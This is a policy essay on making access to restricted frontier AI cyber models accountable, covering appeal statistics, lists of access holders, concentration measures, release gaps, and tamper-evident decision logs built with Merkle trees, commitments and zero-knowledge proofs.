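Default decisions raise the rates for all cases. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may rule in the user's favour without judging the original decision, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. A default is evidence that the platform did not cooperate, but not that its original decision was wrong.

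The 35% figure for account suspensions is the closest comparison with Anthropic's bans. It is based on less than 3% of the more than 5,000 suspension disputes the Appeals Centre accepted, and platforms may have sent content mainly in cases they expected to win. People who take a dispute to an outside body are also probably more determined, and more often right, than those who fill in a company's form. The gap between 35% and 10.6% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic bans people more accurately, or that its reviewers are stricter.

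In 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, the platform reversed its decision before a ruling. An AI developer that counted only formal rulings would leave out such reversals. Users also don't always benefit from winning, because the rulings are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. An AI developer should therefore report how many successful appeals led to working access.

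### Written reasons and what attackers learn from them

The US government has published no route for challenging its decisions on frontier models. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed one in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer whose model the government restricts would get notice of the decision and a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials applied. Officials could redact only narrow passages for national security. The developer would also learn what would end the restriction, and could appeal to another government authority.

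De Mooy would have every review end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal authority. With a fixed list, outsiders could count outcomes much as they could count coded reasons. Her right of appeal is for developers, but an organisation that officials leave off the trusted-partner list has the same need for a reason. A harder problem is that the June order describes participation as voluntary, so officials can reply that they have made no formal decision that anyone could appeal. To address this, De Mooy argues that a review should end in release when its time runs out, unless the government names the legal power it is using.

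The main objection to detailed reasons is that attackers could use them to learn how to pass vetting. Anthropic has found that security research programmes are among the routes that people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Suppose a developer makes ten secret checks, and an attacker can present itself in two ways on each, only one of which passes. If each refusal names one failed check, the attacker will get through after at most ten refusals, but if refusals give no reason, it may have to try all 1,024 combinations (2^10).

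Withholding reasons protects less than this suggests, because a network with 20,000 accounts could try every combination at once if applying were easy. Much of the protection comes from requiring something hard to get for each attempt, such as a real passport or a registered company. Honest applicants mostly have one identity and can't experiment, so withholding reasons hurts them more.

The objection is also much stronger for some codes than for others. An attacker gains little from learning that it failed a published security requirement, but could gain a lot from learning which customer or payment made a reviewer suspicious. When the code is misuse risk, a developer could give the applicant only the code and the kind of evidence that might change the decision, and let the appeal reviewer see the whole file. The applicant would be arguing against evidence it can't see, so the reviewer would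 have to test that evidence on its behalf. For government decisions, the reviewer would need clearance to read the classified grounds. Without clearance, the reviewer would be in the same position as the Appeals Centre when a platform sends it nothing, and could only accept the decision on trust or overturn it by default.

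## Who holds each capability tier

Figures on refusals, waits and appeals describe organisations that asked for access, but they leave out some important holders. For example, the Glasswing members who moved to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier in October needed no new approval, so a report on that tier's decisions since then would omit all of them.

A count of holders includes everyone who has the tier on a given day, however they got it. Suppose a developer called Elm has 200 holders in its top tier. It invited 150 of them before it opened applications, and 120 of those were large customers. It then approved 10 of the 20 applications from large customers and 40 of the 80 from everyone else. Elm's decision figures would show the same 50% approval rate for both groups, but 130 of its 200 holders (65%) would be large customers.

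Early choices about access also carry over to later models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced in June that Mythos 5 was available to a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's choice of Preview customers in April therefore determined who got the stronger model first.

### The table an outsider would want

An outsider would want a table of holders for each tier, with at least the entries below. The last column shows what Anthropic has published about Specialized Access, or about the Glasswing members who moved into it.

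| Entry | What it should record | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Models, and which safeguards are off | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models; authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Size | Organisations and individual users | No count of organisations; up to 25 users each |
| Kind | Company, charity, government body, developer's own staff | Industries of the group added in June |
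| Country | Headquarters and location of users | "More than 15 countries" for the June group |
| Route in | Application, invitation or transfer | Glasswing members transferred; newcomers apply |
| Start | First day of working access | Announcement dates only |
| Ties | Investor, large customer, supplier, official | None found |

The country entry needs care because one holder can make it look as if the whole country has access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its launch. But in late May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said British banks had no access to Mythos, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*.

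The table should include a developer's own staff because they get access to any model first. Anthropic listed itself among Glasswing's twelve launch members, and it had spent several weeks searching for software flaws with Mythos Preview before it announced the model. The staff row should state how many employees can use the least restricted version and for what work. Otherwise a developer could deny access to everyone outside the company and report the tier as empty.

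Government bodies are holders too. Anthropic's help page now has a route for government red teams, which must name their lead, give their approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. At least one agency seems to have had a Mythos model long before that route existed. In April, Axios cited two sources saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview. One source said the NSA was among the holders that Anthropic had not named. At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

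The NSA case is also a reason to record what each holder uses the model for. Anthropic set up Glasswing for defence, and Axios found that most other holders were scanning their own systems. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA later began using the model to plan offensive operations, though it is unclear whether the agency has used it in live ones. If the report is right, a list of holders' names would not show this change in use.

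### Ties between holders and decision-makers

Several of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners have business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services, including Mythos Preview for other Glasswing members. All three have announced investments in Anthropic, as has the chipmaker Nvidia, another launch partner.

This is only weak evidence of favouritism, because these companies also make some of the world's most widely used software and hardware. Anyone who picked partners purely by the damage that an attack on them could do would probably choose all four. A fairer test starts from a list of critical organisations that somebody other than the developer drew up. Suppose such a list has 100 names, of which 20 have ties to Elm and 80 do not:

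| | On the list | Hold Elm's top tier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Elm | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| No ties | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Organisations with ties make up only 29% of these 56 holders, but they were much more likely to get access than others on the same list. Elm could reply that they are also the most critical organisations on the list. Outsiders could check this by comparing similarly critical organisations with and without ties.

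How a tie is defined matters as much as how many ties are counted. Anthropic gave Glasswing members usage credits and planned to charge them $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out, so nearly every holder eventually becomes a customer. A useful definition of a large customer would be based on spending in the year before access, to exclude business that the access created.

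The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, and its own agencies use Mythos models. An agency that wanted to keep a capability to itself, perhaps for espionage, would have a reason to want few others to have access. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a table that left out government bodies would hide the conflict of interest.

### Having access and using it

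A holder may rarely or never use its access. The table should therefore separate organisations that have been offered access, been approved, received working access, and used the model in the past 30 days. If Elm advertises 200 holders but only 60 have used the tier in the past 30 days, the tier is much less open in practice than it sounds.

Anthropic already has some of these figures. On its developer platform, each organisation's administrators can see how many workspaces are active and, in the upper tiers, how many seats are filled. But every administrator takes up a seat, even one who never does security testing, so counting filled seats would overstate the number of people using the model. Tokens are a better measure of use, and Anthropic must count them because it charges by the token, even for customers whose prompts it does not keep.

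Unused access can have innocent causes. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the security requirements, and a water utility may have nobody free to deal with what a scan finds. If most inactive holders lack the staff to use the model and most active ones are large technology companies, the developer would have good reason to offer help along with access.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for the use of a model. To calculate it, we square each holder's percentage share of total use and add up the squares. The result is close to zero when many holders each use a little and 10,000 when one holder accounts for all use.

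If Elm's 200 holders all use its top tier equally, each has a share of 0.5%. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, and 200 × 0.25 = 50.

Now suppose that ten of the 200 holders each account for 8% of use, and the other 190 share the remaining 20% equally. The ten contribute 10 × 8² = 640 to the index. The others have about 0.105% each and contribute about 2 in total, so the index is about 642. Dividing 10,000 by 642 gives about 16, which means that, by this measure, the 200-holder tier is as concentrated as one with 16 equal holders.

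Simply admitting more organisations does little to improve the index. If Elm admits 1,000 more organisations and the ten largest users keep their 80%, the number of holders rises from 200 to 1,200, but the index falls only from 642 to 640.

The result depends on who counts as one holder. If the ten largest users belong to five corporate groups of two companies each, every group has 16% of use and the index doubles to about 1,282, equivalent to about eight equal holders. Including Elm's own staff has an even larger effect. If they use the model as much as all outside holders combined, they have half of the total, and everyone else's share is halved. The index becomes 50² + 642/4, or about 2,660, equivalent to fewer than four equal holders. Elm should publish the index both with and without its own use.

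Use can be concentrated among a few holders and still benefit many organizations when those holders are security companies with many clients. Anthropic lets approved holders use Claude on their customers' behalf, as long as the customers receive only finished work that the holder's staff have reviewed. One such firm might account for 8% of use and protect 5,000 small businesses. A count of the customers served would help show how widely the benefits are shared.

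Heavy use can also reflect how much code an organisation has. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. A small charity would have too little code to match those numbers, even if it were just as welcome to use the model.

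A developer should calculate a separate concentration index for the resources it allocates, such as free credits and usage limits. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement does not break down credits by member. If use is concentrated but credits are spread evenly, the holders' own needs probably explain the concentration, whereas if ten holders received 80% of the credits, Anthropic would have chosen that distribution.

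The index also doesn't reflect who the holders are. Replacing ten hospitals with ten of Elm's investors would leave it at 642, so the index can only supplement the table of ties.

### Time gaps between tiers

The time gap between tiers is the number of days from the first restricted use of an ability to its general release. The table gives the gaps for two general releases in 2026 and for one group of abilities that Anthropic still restricts.

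| Ability | First restricted use | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities of Anthropic's Mythos class | 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 9 June (Fable 5) | 63 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos-class exploit writing and penetration testing | 7 April | None by 5 December | At least 242 days |

The table takes Fable 5's release date from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. For GPT-5.6, it uses OpenAI's planned release date, which Holmberg (2026) reported a day earlier in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

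The length of the gap depends on which dates are used. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so 63 days is a minimum. The gap also reopened during the June suspension of Fable 5, when some early partners still had Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Measured from 7 April to 1 July, the gap was 85 days.

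A developer can make the gap look shorter by choosing which ability to measure. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November, so the gap for their shared abilities was zero. Offensive cybersecurity remained restricted, so its gap is still growing. Reports should include that gap at its current length, as they should for requests that are still undecided. They should also list the gap for each ability separately. Fable 5.1, for example, closed the gap for finding vulnerabilities but not for exploiting them.

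A longer gap is reasonable if a new model is more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it found that the model might reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its risk framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that approved Daybreak organisations got Astra on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days, while the strongest cybersecurity abilities stayed with a small group of testers. OpenAI had defined the threshold before Astra existed, so it did not create the threshold to justify slowing this release.

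A widening gap is more suspicious if the ability stays the same and releasing it has not become more dangerous. Suppose Elm restricts an ability for 60 days with one model and for 150 days with the next. If a rival has sold an equally capable model to any buyer since day 90, the last 60 days of Elm's restriction did little to stop attackers, unless the rival's safeguards were much better. If most of those with access during those 60 days were Elm's investors and large customers, exclusive control becomes a more plausible explanation.

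### Who joined Glasswing in June

Anthropic published the industries of the roughly 150 organisations it invited to join Glasswing in June, but refused to name the organisations. It told reporters, "We're not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly," according to the Australian trade publication IDM. Journalists and the organisations have since supplied some of the names, though the reliability of these reports varies widely.

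The main press report is the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, from 2 June. It named Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, Euroclear, Swift and Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, without giving a source. It cited "people familiar with the matter" for the access of NATO and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, and one such person for a list of 14 countries. That list must be incomplete, since Anthropic had announced more than 15.

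Other outlets soon repeated the claim about NATO. Bellan (2026), in *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries*, credited the Financial Times and asked Anthropic to confirm the names, and SiliconANGLE credited the same newspaper, so neither report adds to the original evidence. CPO Magazine made a stronger claim, that NATO had "independently confirmed" that it would join. A statement from NATO would be much better evidence, but if the magazine didn't have one, the claim became more certain only because outlets repeated it.

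ENISA's case is better documented, and it shows how the press can come to report an offer as access. The first report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), appeared on 1 June. It relied on anonymous sources and said only that Anthropic was going to let ENISA join. An ENISA spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia the same day that the two sides were still agreeing the conditions, including how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems (*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, 2026). A day later, the Financial Times reported that ENISA had been "given access".

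An ENISA source said that access "has not yet been confirmed", according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* also reported that the agency had no active access. Both reports are hard to reconcile with Constantin's account that ENISA lost its access when the US government intervened on 12 June. Perhaps ENISA had the model for a few days in between, or perhaps it lost only the offer of access.

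The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The confirmation came 156 days after Anthropic announced access for the first Glasswing partners. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

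Newman also reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model, which makes it less likely that the agency was too risky a holder. The delay probably had more to do with American restrictions on Anthropic and months of negotiation over terms. A dated table of holders would have shown when ENISA received the offer, agreed to the terms and could first use Anthropic's model.

CyberScoop, citing anonymous sources, named Netskope and the security company Rubrik, which then publicly confirmed that it had joined. Including a South Korean government agency that CPO Magazine named, these reports identify 12 of the roughly 150 organisations, or 8%. Those 12 are also a poor sample, since journalists look for famous names and security vendors like to advertise.

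### Four ways to publish a list of holders

A developer does not have to choose between naming everyone and naming nobody. The table compares four options.

| Form | What outsiders learn | Main weakness | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public list | Every name | Possible security cost to holders | Glasswing's launch partners, but not the other initial members |
| List with consent | The names of those that agree | Holders with awkward ties can opt out | OpenAI's 17 named organisations in April |
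| Categories only | Totals by industry, country or tie | Outsiders must trust the developer's sorting | Glasswing's June group |
| Confidential list held by an auditor | The auditor's findings | Depends on the auditor's independence | None found |

A list that names only the holders who consent can be very misleading even if it includes most of them. Suppose 40 of Elm's 200 holders have ties to it. If 90% of those without ties agree to be named but only 30% of those with ties do, the list will name 144 holders without ties and 12 with them. Outsiders would see 78% of all holders and conclude that 8% have ties, when the true figure is 20%. Elm could largely correct this by also publishing the number of holders it left out, broken down by type of tie.

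Holders sometimes publish information without waiting for the developer. One company announced its approval in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* and issued a map of how the industry uses the programme. Such a map can show outsiders what some holders do with their access, but it can't reliably show which holders it leaves out.

Categories reveal less about individual holders but can still expose favouritism if the developer combines them. Anthropic's statement that the June group included power and water companies doesn't show whether those companies had ties to Anthropic. Readers could detect possible favouritism if Anthropic also reported, for example, that 30 of 50 power companies were already large customers and that those 30 got access two months before the rest.

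The strongest objection to a full list is that attackers might use it to choose targets. Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, agrees that approved organisations become valuable targets. But he told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy", and called for transparency that others can verify.

A confidential list could meet both concerns if an independent party kept it. OpenAI said at the time that it had shared the list of participants in its GPT-5.6 preview with the US government but not with the public. The government had asked for the restriction, so it could not independently check who benefited.

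An auditor could also find financial ties between access holders and the developer that a full public list would not reveal. Anyone can look up Amazon's investment in Anthropic, but a private contract worth $50 million a year may appear only in the developer's accounts. With access to those accounts, the auditor could check every holder against the developer's customers and investors and publish the totals without naming anyone.

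## Audit trails and tamper-evident records

An auditor who receives a confidential list of access holders can't tell from the list alone whether the developer removed or changed entries beforehand. Whoever keeps a record can usually rewrite it, so an audit trail is much more useful if outsiders can detect changes. Cryptography offers inexpensive ways to detect them, including one that web browsers already rely on. Cryptography can't ensure that the original entries are true, however, so an auditor also has to compare the trail with the developer's other systems.

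### Logs of use and logs of decisions

A usage log records who sent requests to a model and when, while a decision log records who asked for access, what answer they got, who gave it and why. Developers that charge by the token need a usage log to bill customers, but they have much less commercial need for a good decision log.

Usage logs help detect stolen and idle accounts, but they are of little use for detecting favouritism because organisations without access never appear in them.

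The detailed logs that the unpublished US framework reportedly requires during government reviews cover who accesses a model, so they are also usage logs. They could help trace a leak or show that one agency had used a model heavily before its release, but they would not show why one company became a trusted partner and another did not. Axios also reported that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review, which makes it more important to record who decided what.

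### The decision record

The table shows a possible record for one request to an invented developer called Fir.

| Field | Example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Request date | 3 March, by email | The full wait, including for informal requests |
| Tier | Asked for the top tier | Whether the applicant got what it wanted |
| Applicant category | Security firm that also sells an AI model | Differences between groups |
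| Criteria version | Version 4, in force since 1 February | Whether the rule existed before the request |
| Evidence seen | Registration, two references, security form | Whether similar applicants had to send the same things |
| Decision | Lower tier only, 19 March | Partial grants |
| Reason code | Misuse risk | Changes in the mix of reasons |
| Decision-maker | Reviewer 12, then a vice-president | Whether executives step in for some applicants |
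| Outside instructions | Call from a government office, 17 March | Who really decided |
| Conflicts of interest | Vice-president owns shares in a rival of the applicant | Whether someone else should have decided |
| Expiry | 19 March next year | Whether Fir reviews old decisions or just lets them run on |
| Appeal | Filed 25 March, refused 8 April by reviewer 31 | Whether a different person looked at the case |

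It is easy to forget to record which version of the criteria applied to a decision. Anthropic's list of possible grounds for ineligibility was on its help page in October but gone by early December. An auditor who reviewed an October refusal a year later without knowing which rules applied might think it was arbitrary when it had followed the rules in force at the time, or might miss that it had broken them.

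A field in the access record for outside instructions could settle the dispute over whether US officials approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, at least for readers cleared to see it. Reviewers should have to write "none" if there were no instructions, because an employee who writes a false "none" takes a bigger personal risk than one who leaves the field blank.

Fir also has to add to the record without editing existing entries. When reviewer 31 refuses the appeal, Fir should add a new entry that refers to the March decision and leave the original entry unchanged. If Fir edited old entries instead, reversing a decision could erase the evidence of the original mistake.

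### From a hash to a tamper-evident log

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, however long the input is. A tiny change to the input gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

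Suppose Fir publishes the hash of each decision record on the day of the decision. If Fir later changes "misuse risk" to "security requirements unmet" and gives the altered record to an auditor, the hash the auditor computes will not match the published one. This method reveals the change, but outsiders have to save a separate hash for every decision.

In a hash chain, each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If Fir alters entry 5, the hash of entry 5 changes, so entry 6 has to change as well, and so on up to the newest entry. Outsiders therefore need to save only the newest hash to detect a change anywhere in the chain. The protection depends on somebody outside Fir having a copy of that hash, because Fir could alter an entry and then recalculate the whole chain.

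In a hash chain of 1,024 entries, an applicant would need about a thousand other hashes to confirm that one of the first entries is still there. A Merkle tree cuts this number by combining hashes in pairs. The computer hashes every entry, then hashes each pair of neighbouring results, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, is left. With 1,024 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 512 hashes, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves the root.

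The technical standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, includes an example with seven entries. The hashes of the first six entries are a, b, c, d, e and f, and the hash of the seventh is j. They combine as follows:

| New hash | Made from |
|---|---|
| g | a and b |
| h | c and d |
| i | e and f |
| k | g and h |
| l | i and j |
| Root | k and l |

Suppose the fourth entry is about an applicant called Gorse, which has a copy of the entry and knows the published root. To prove that the entry is in the log, Fir sends Gorse an inclusion proof made up of three hashes, c, g and l. Gorse hashes its own copy to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l. If the result equals the published root, the log contains an entry that matches Gorse's copy exactly. Gorse learns nothing about the other six applicants except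 their number and a few hashes.

An inclusion proof for a log of 1,024 entries contains 10 hashes, one for each round of pairing, and takes up 320 bytes. For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes.

Gorse also needs to know that Fir has only added entries since Gorse last looked, which Fir can show with a consistency proof. Suppose Gorse saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven, and Fir sends Gorse the hash l. If k and l combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged, because any change to them would have changed k. If the log had six entries when Gorse last looked, Fir would send i, j and k. Gorse would rebuild the old root from k and i, then the new root from all three. Even for a log of 1,024 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 11 hashes.

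Fir also signs each root with a digital signature, a code that only Fir can produce but anyone can verify. Fir then can't deny having signed a root that turns out to be embarrassing.

### The public log of website certificates

Merkle trees already protect a public record of decisions by powerful private organisations. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file used to verify its identity. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's site to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank.

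Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities issue. Laurie and colleagues write that the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate for a bank, for example, but do let the bank discover it. They also note that the method would work for any kind of data, given some rule about what belongs in the log.

Certificate authorities use the logs because browsers effectively require it. Chrome blocks a connection if a publicly trusted certificate lacks information from the logs, and visitors may see a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. Chrome also considers how many logs have accepted the certificate and who runs those logs, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*.

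A developer could copy this by programming its servers to switch on a restricted tier only for accounts with a logged approval. The comparison is limited, though, because Fir would run both the log and the servers that check it, whereas browser makers, certificate authorities and website owners are mostly separate organisations that can detect each other's misconduct. Refusals are a bigger problem because they take effect even if nobody logs them, while a false certificate is useless unless a browser accepts it.

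Receipts would help with refusals. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes as a promise to log the certificate publicly. Chrome used to check only the signature on the promise, and Stark and Thompson designed a way for it to check that the certificate had been logged. Fir could likewise give all applicants a signed receipt on the day they apply. If the log had no entry for an applicant a week later, the receipt would be hard evidence against Fir. But someone who asks for access by phone probably won't get a receipt.

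Somebody also has to read the log. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them from outside reports and found no evidence that anyone had abused them (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, pointed out that the evidence had been in the public logs and Cloudflare should have been able to detect it. If a specialist in internet security can miss unauthorized certificates for a year and a half, a small testing firm probably won't check every week how Fir has recorded its application.

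The software engineer Filippo Valsorda compares logs that nobody monitors to backups that nobody restores. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, he builds a small public log for encryption keys and recommends outside services that watch it and email users about new entries. An industry association could offer its members a similar service for access decisions. For certificates, Chrome's security engineers do some of this monitoring. According to Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, they check in near real time for availability, missing certificates and consistency, and aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. The browser maker can also stop trusting a bad log, a power that nobody outside Fir would have over Fir's log.

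Operators can also shut their logs down. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, had replaced its older logs with a newer design and planned to shut the old ones down on 28 February 2026. This matters little for certificates, because they expire. But someone in 2036 may want to use access decisions from 2026 to learn how a few companies came to hold a capability first, so outsiders would need to keep full copies of the logs.

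### One log, two versions

Fir could cheat by keeping two logs. It would show the auditor one that omits its refusals of competitors, and show each refused competitor one that includes the refusal. Both logs would be valid Merkle trees, and every proof would pass verification. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this, and leave the solution to other work.

The trick fails as soon as the auditor and a competitor compare roots, because two different logs of the same size have different roots. But the two may never be in contact, and a competitor may not want to reveal that it applied. Witnesses solve this by comparing roots for everyone. A witness is an independent computer that receives each new root, checks the consistency proof against the last root it signed, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Outsiders then accept a root only if enough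 witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are 15 witnesses and outsiders require 10 signatures. Two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does this. If outsiders required only eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough for both versions to be accepted.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network with fifteen dedicated witness devices. Trusted custodians keep the devices, but one team at Google is behind the whole network, and the article calls for more independent operators. Universities and public bodies in several countries could act as witnesses for a log of AI access decisions. They would see only hashes, so they wouldn't need security clearance, but they also couldn't tell whether an entry was true.

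Fir might instead show the auditor an old version of the log that ends before the refusals. The old root has genuine signatures from enough witnesses. Valsorda found this gap in his own first design and closed it by checking when the witnesses signed.

### Checking decisions that stay secret

Fir may have good reasons to keep a decision record secret, but a plain hash does not hide a predictable record. An outsider who knows the format could hash "refused, misuse risk" with the name of every security company in the country and look for matches in the log. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. Fir adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, so the outsider would have to guess that number too. To open the commitment later, Fir reveals the record and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the hash in the log.

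*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes a commitment as being like a document in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read it, and its author can't swap it for another. Fir could seal each field separately, then open the date, tier, decision and reason code for the applicant, and the other fields only for an auditor.

Commitments are especially useful against reasons invented afterwards. Mythos 5 stayed limited to American organisations after the US government lifted the June controls, and the government has not published why. If officials gave a reason next year, outsiders could not tell whether it was the original one. A commitment published on 30 June would have kept the reason secret while letting outsiders check any later explanation against the commitment.

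Officials could refuse to open the commitment, or lose the random number. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish whoever made the commitment and assume the worst about the missing content. Valsorda saves the original data before he adds its hash to the log, because outsiders couldn't tell an accidental loss from a refusal to disclose.

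Zero-knowledge proofs go further by proving a statement about a sealed record without opening it. Suppose Ann wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, and he still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern versions replace this conversation with a short file that the prover publishes and anyone can check.

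Kroll and colleagues apply cryptographic commitments to decisions that software makes. The decision-maker commits separately to its policy, the facts of a case and the outcome, then proves that applying the policy to those facts gives that outcome. Anyone can also check whether every decision used the same sealed policy. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied rules it had announced, in the same way each time. The decision-maker should also commit to the policy well before it sees the applications, so that it can't tailor the policy to the people it wants to refuse.

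A proof can even test for bias. Their example is a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Fir could prove that its software would have given the same answer if the applicant had not been a competitor. Paired testing is an attempt to answer the same question with matched applications.

Such proofs are limited because people make many of the important decisions. Software can check that a business registration is at least a year old or that a firm employs two certified testers. It can't easily judge how much an applicant would help cybersecurity as a whole, which is one of OpenAI's criteria. A human reviewer has to score that, and the proof doesn't check whether the score is right. If Fir's reviewers gave every competitor a low score, each refusal would still come with a valid proof. A developer could also apply a bad rule consistently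 and produce valid proofs.

A developer could make some choices without a reviewer's judgement. If Fir has computing power for 100 new holders and 300 applicants meet its requirements, it could draw lots. Kroll and colleagues show how to let others check such a draw. The developer commits to a random number in advance and combines it with numbers from the applicants and from a trusted third party, so nobody can manipulate the result and anyone with the inputs can repeat the draw.

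Sometimes both the rule and the case are secret. The US framework, for example, uses a classified threshold to determine which AI models it covers. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) propose a record-keeping system for this situation. Its operator can prove that secret records comply with secret rules, cannot back-date an entry, and has to account for deletions. Officials who used it could prove that they had applied the same threshold to every developer, though not that the threshold was sensible. Such proof would have been valuable in June, when Anthropic found that competitors' models could reproduce the demonstration that had led to its suspension.

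### A design for sealed surveillance orders

The most detailed test of these methods concerned electronic surveillance in the United States. When the police want someone's emails, they ask a judge for an order and take it to a technology company. The judge often seals the order to keep the suspect from finding out, and may forbid the company to mention it. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests for data from US law enforcement agencies, affecting 57,392 accounts.

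Stephen Smith, a federal judge, has complained that courts forget to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Hardly anyone appeals the orders, because the suspect doesn't know about them and the company saves money by complying. Similarly, an organisation that a developer leaves off an invitation list can't challenge the decision if it never hears about it.

Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version, in which everyone posts to a public log that nobody can edit:

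1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.

When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment. If the court declines, the refusal becomes public, as MIT News explained. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove only that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

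Courts also need to publish totals without showing each other their cases. The design does this with secure multiparty computation, a way to calculate with numbers that their owners keep secret. Each judge splits a number into random shares that add up to it and sends one share to each of twelve appeals courts. The table shows a simplified version with two judges and three appeals courts.

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
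|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge (7 orders) | 52 | −31 | −14 | 7 |
| Second judge (4 orders) | 10 | 20 | −26 | 4 |
| Each court's total | 62 | −11 | −40 | 11 |

The courts reveal only their totals, which add up to 11 orders. No court can work out a judge's number from the share it received. In the real design, all twelve courts would have to collude to do so.

Frankle and colleagues built working versions and measured them on one computer with 16 processor cores:

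| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof, without the commitments it refers to | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two sealed records match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a record matches one of 1,000 others | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

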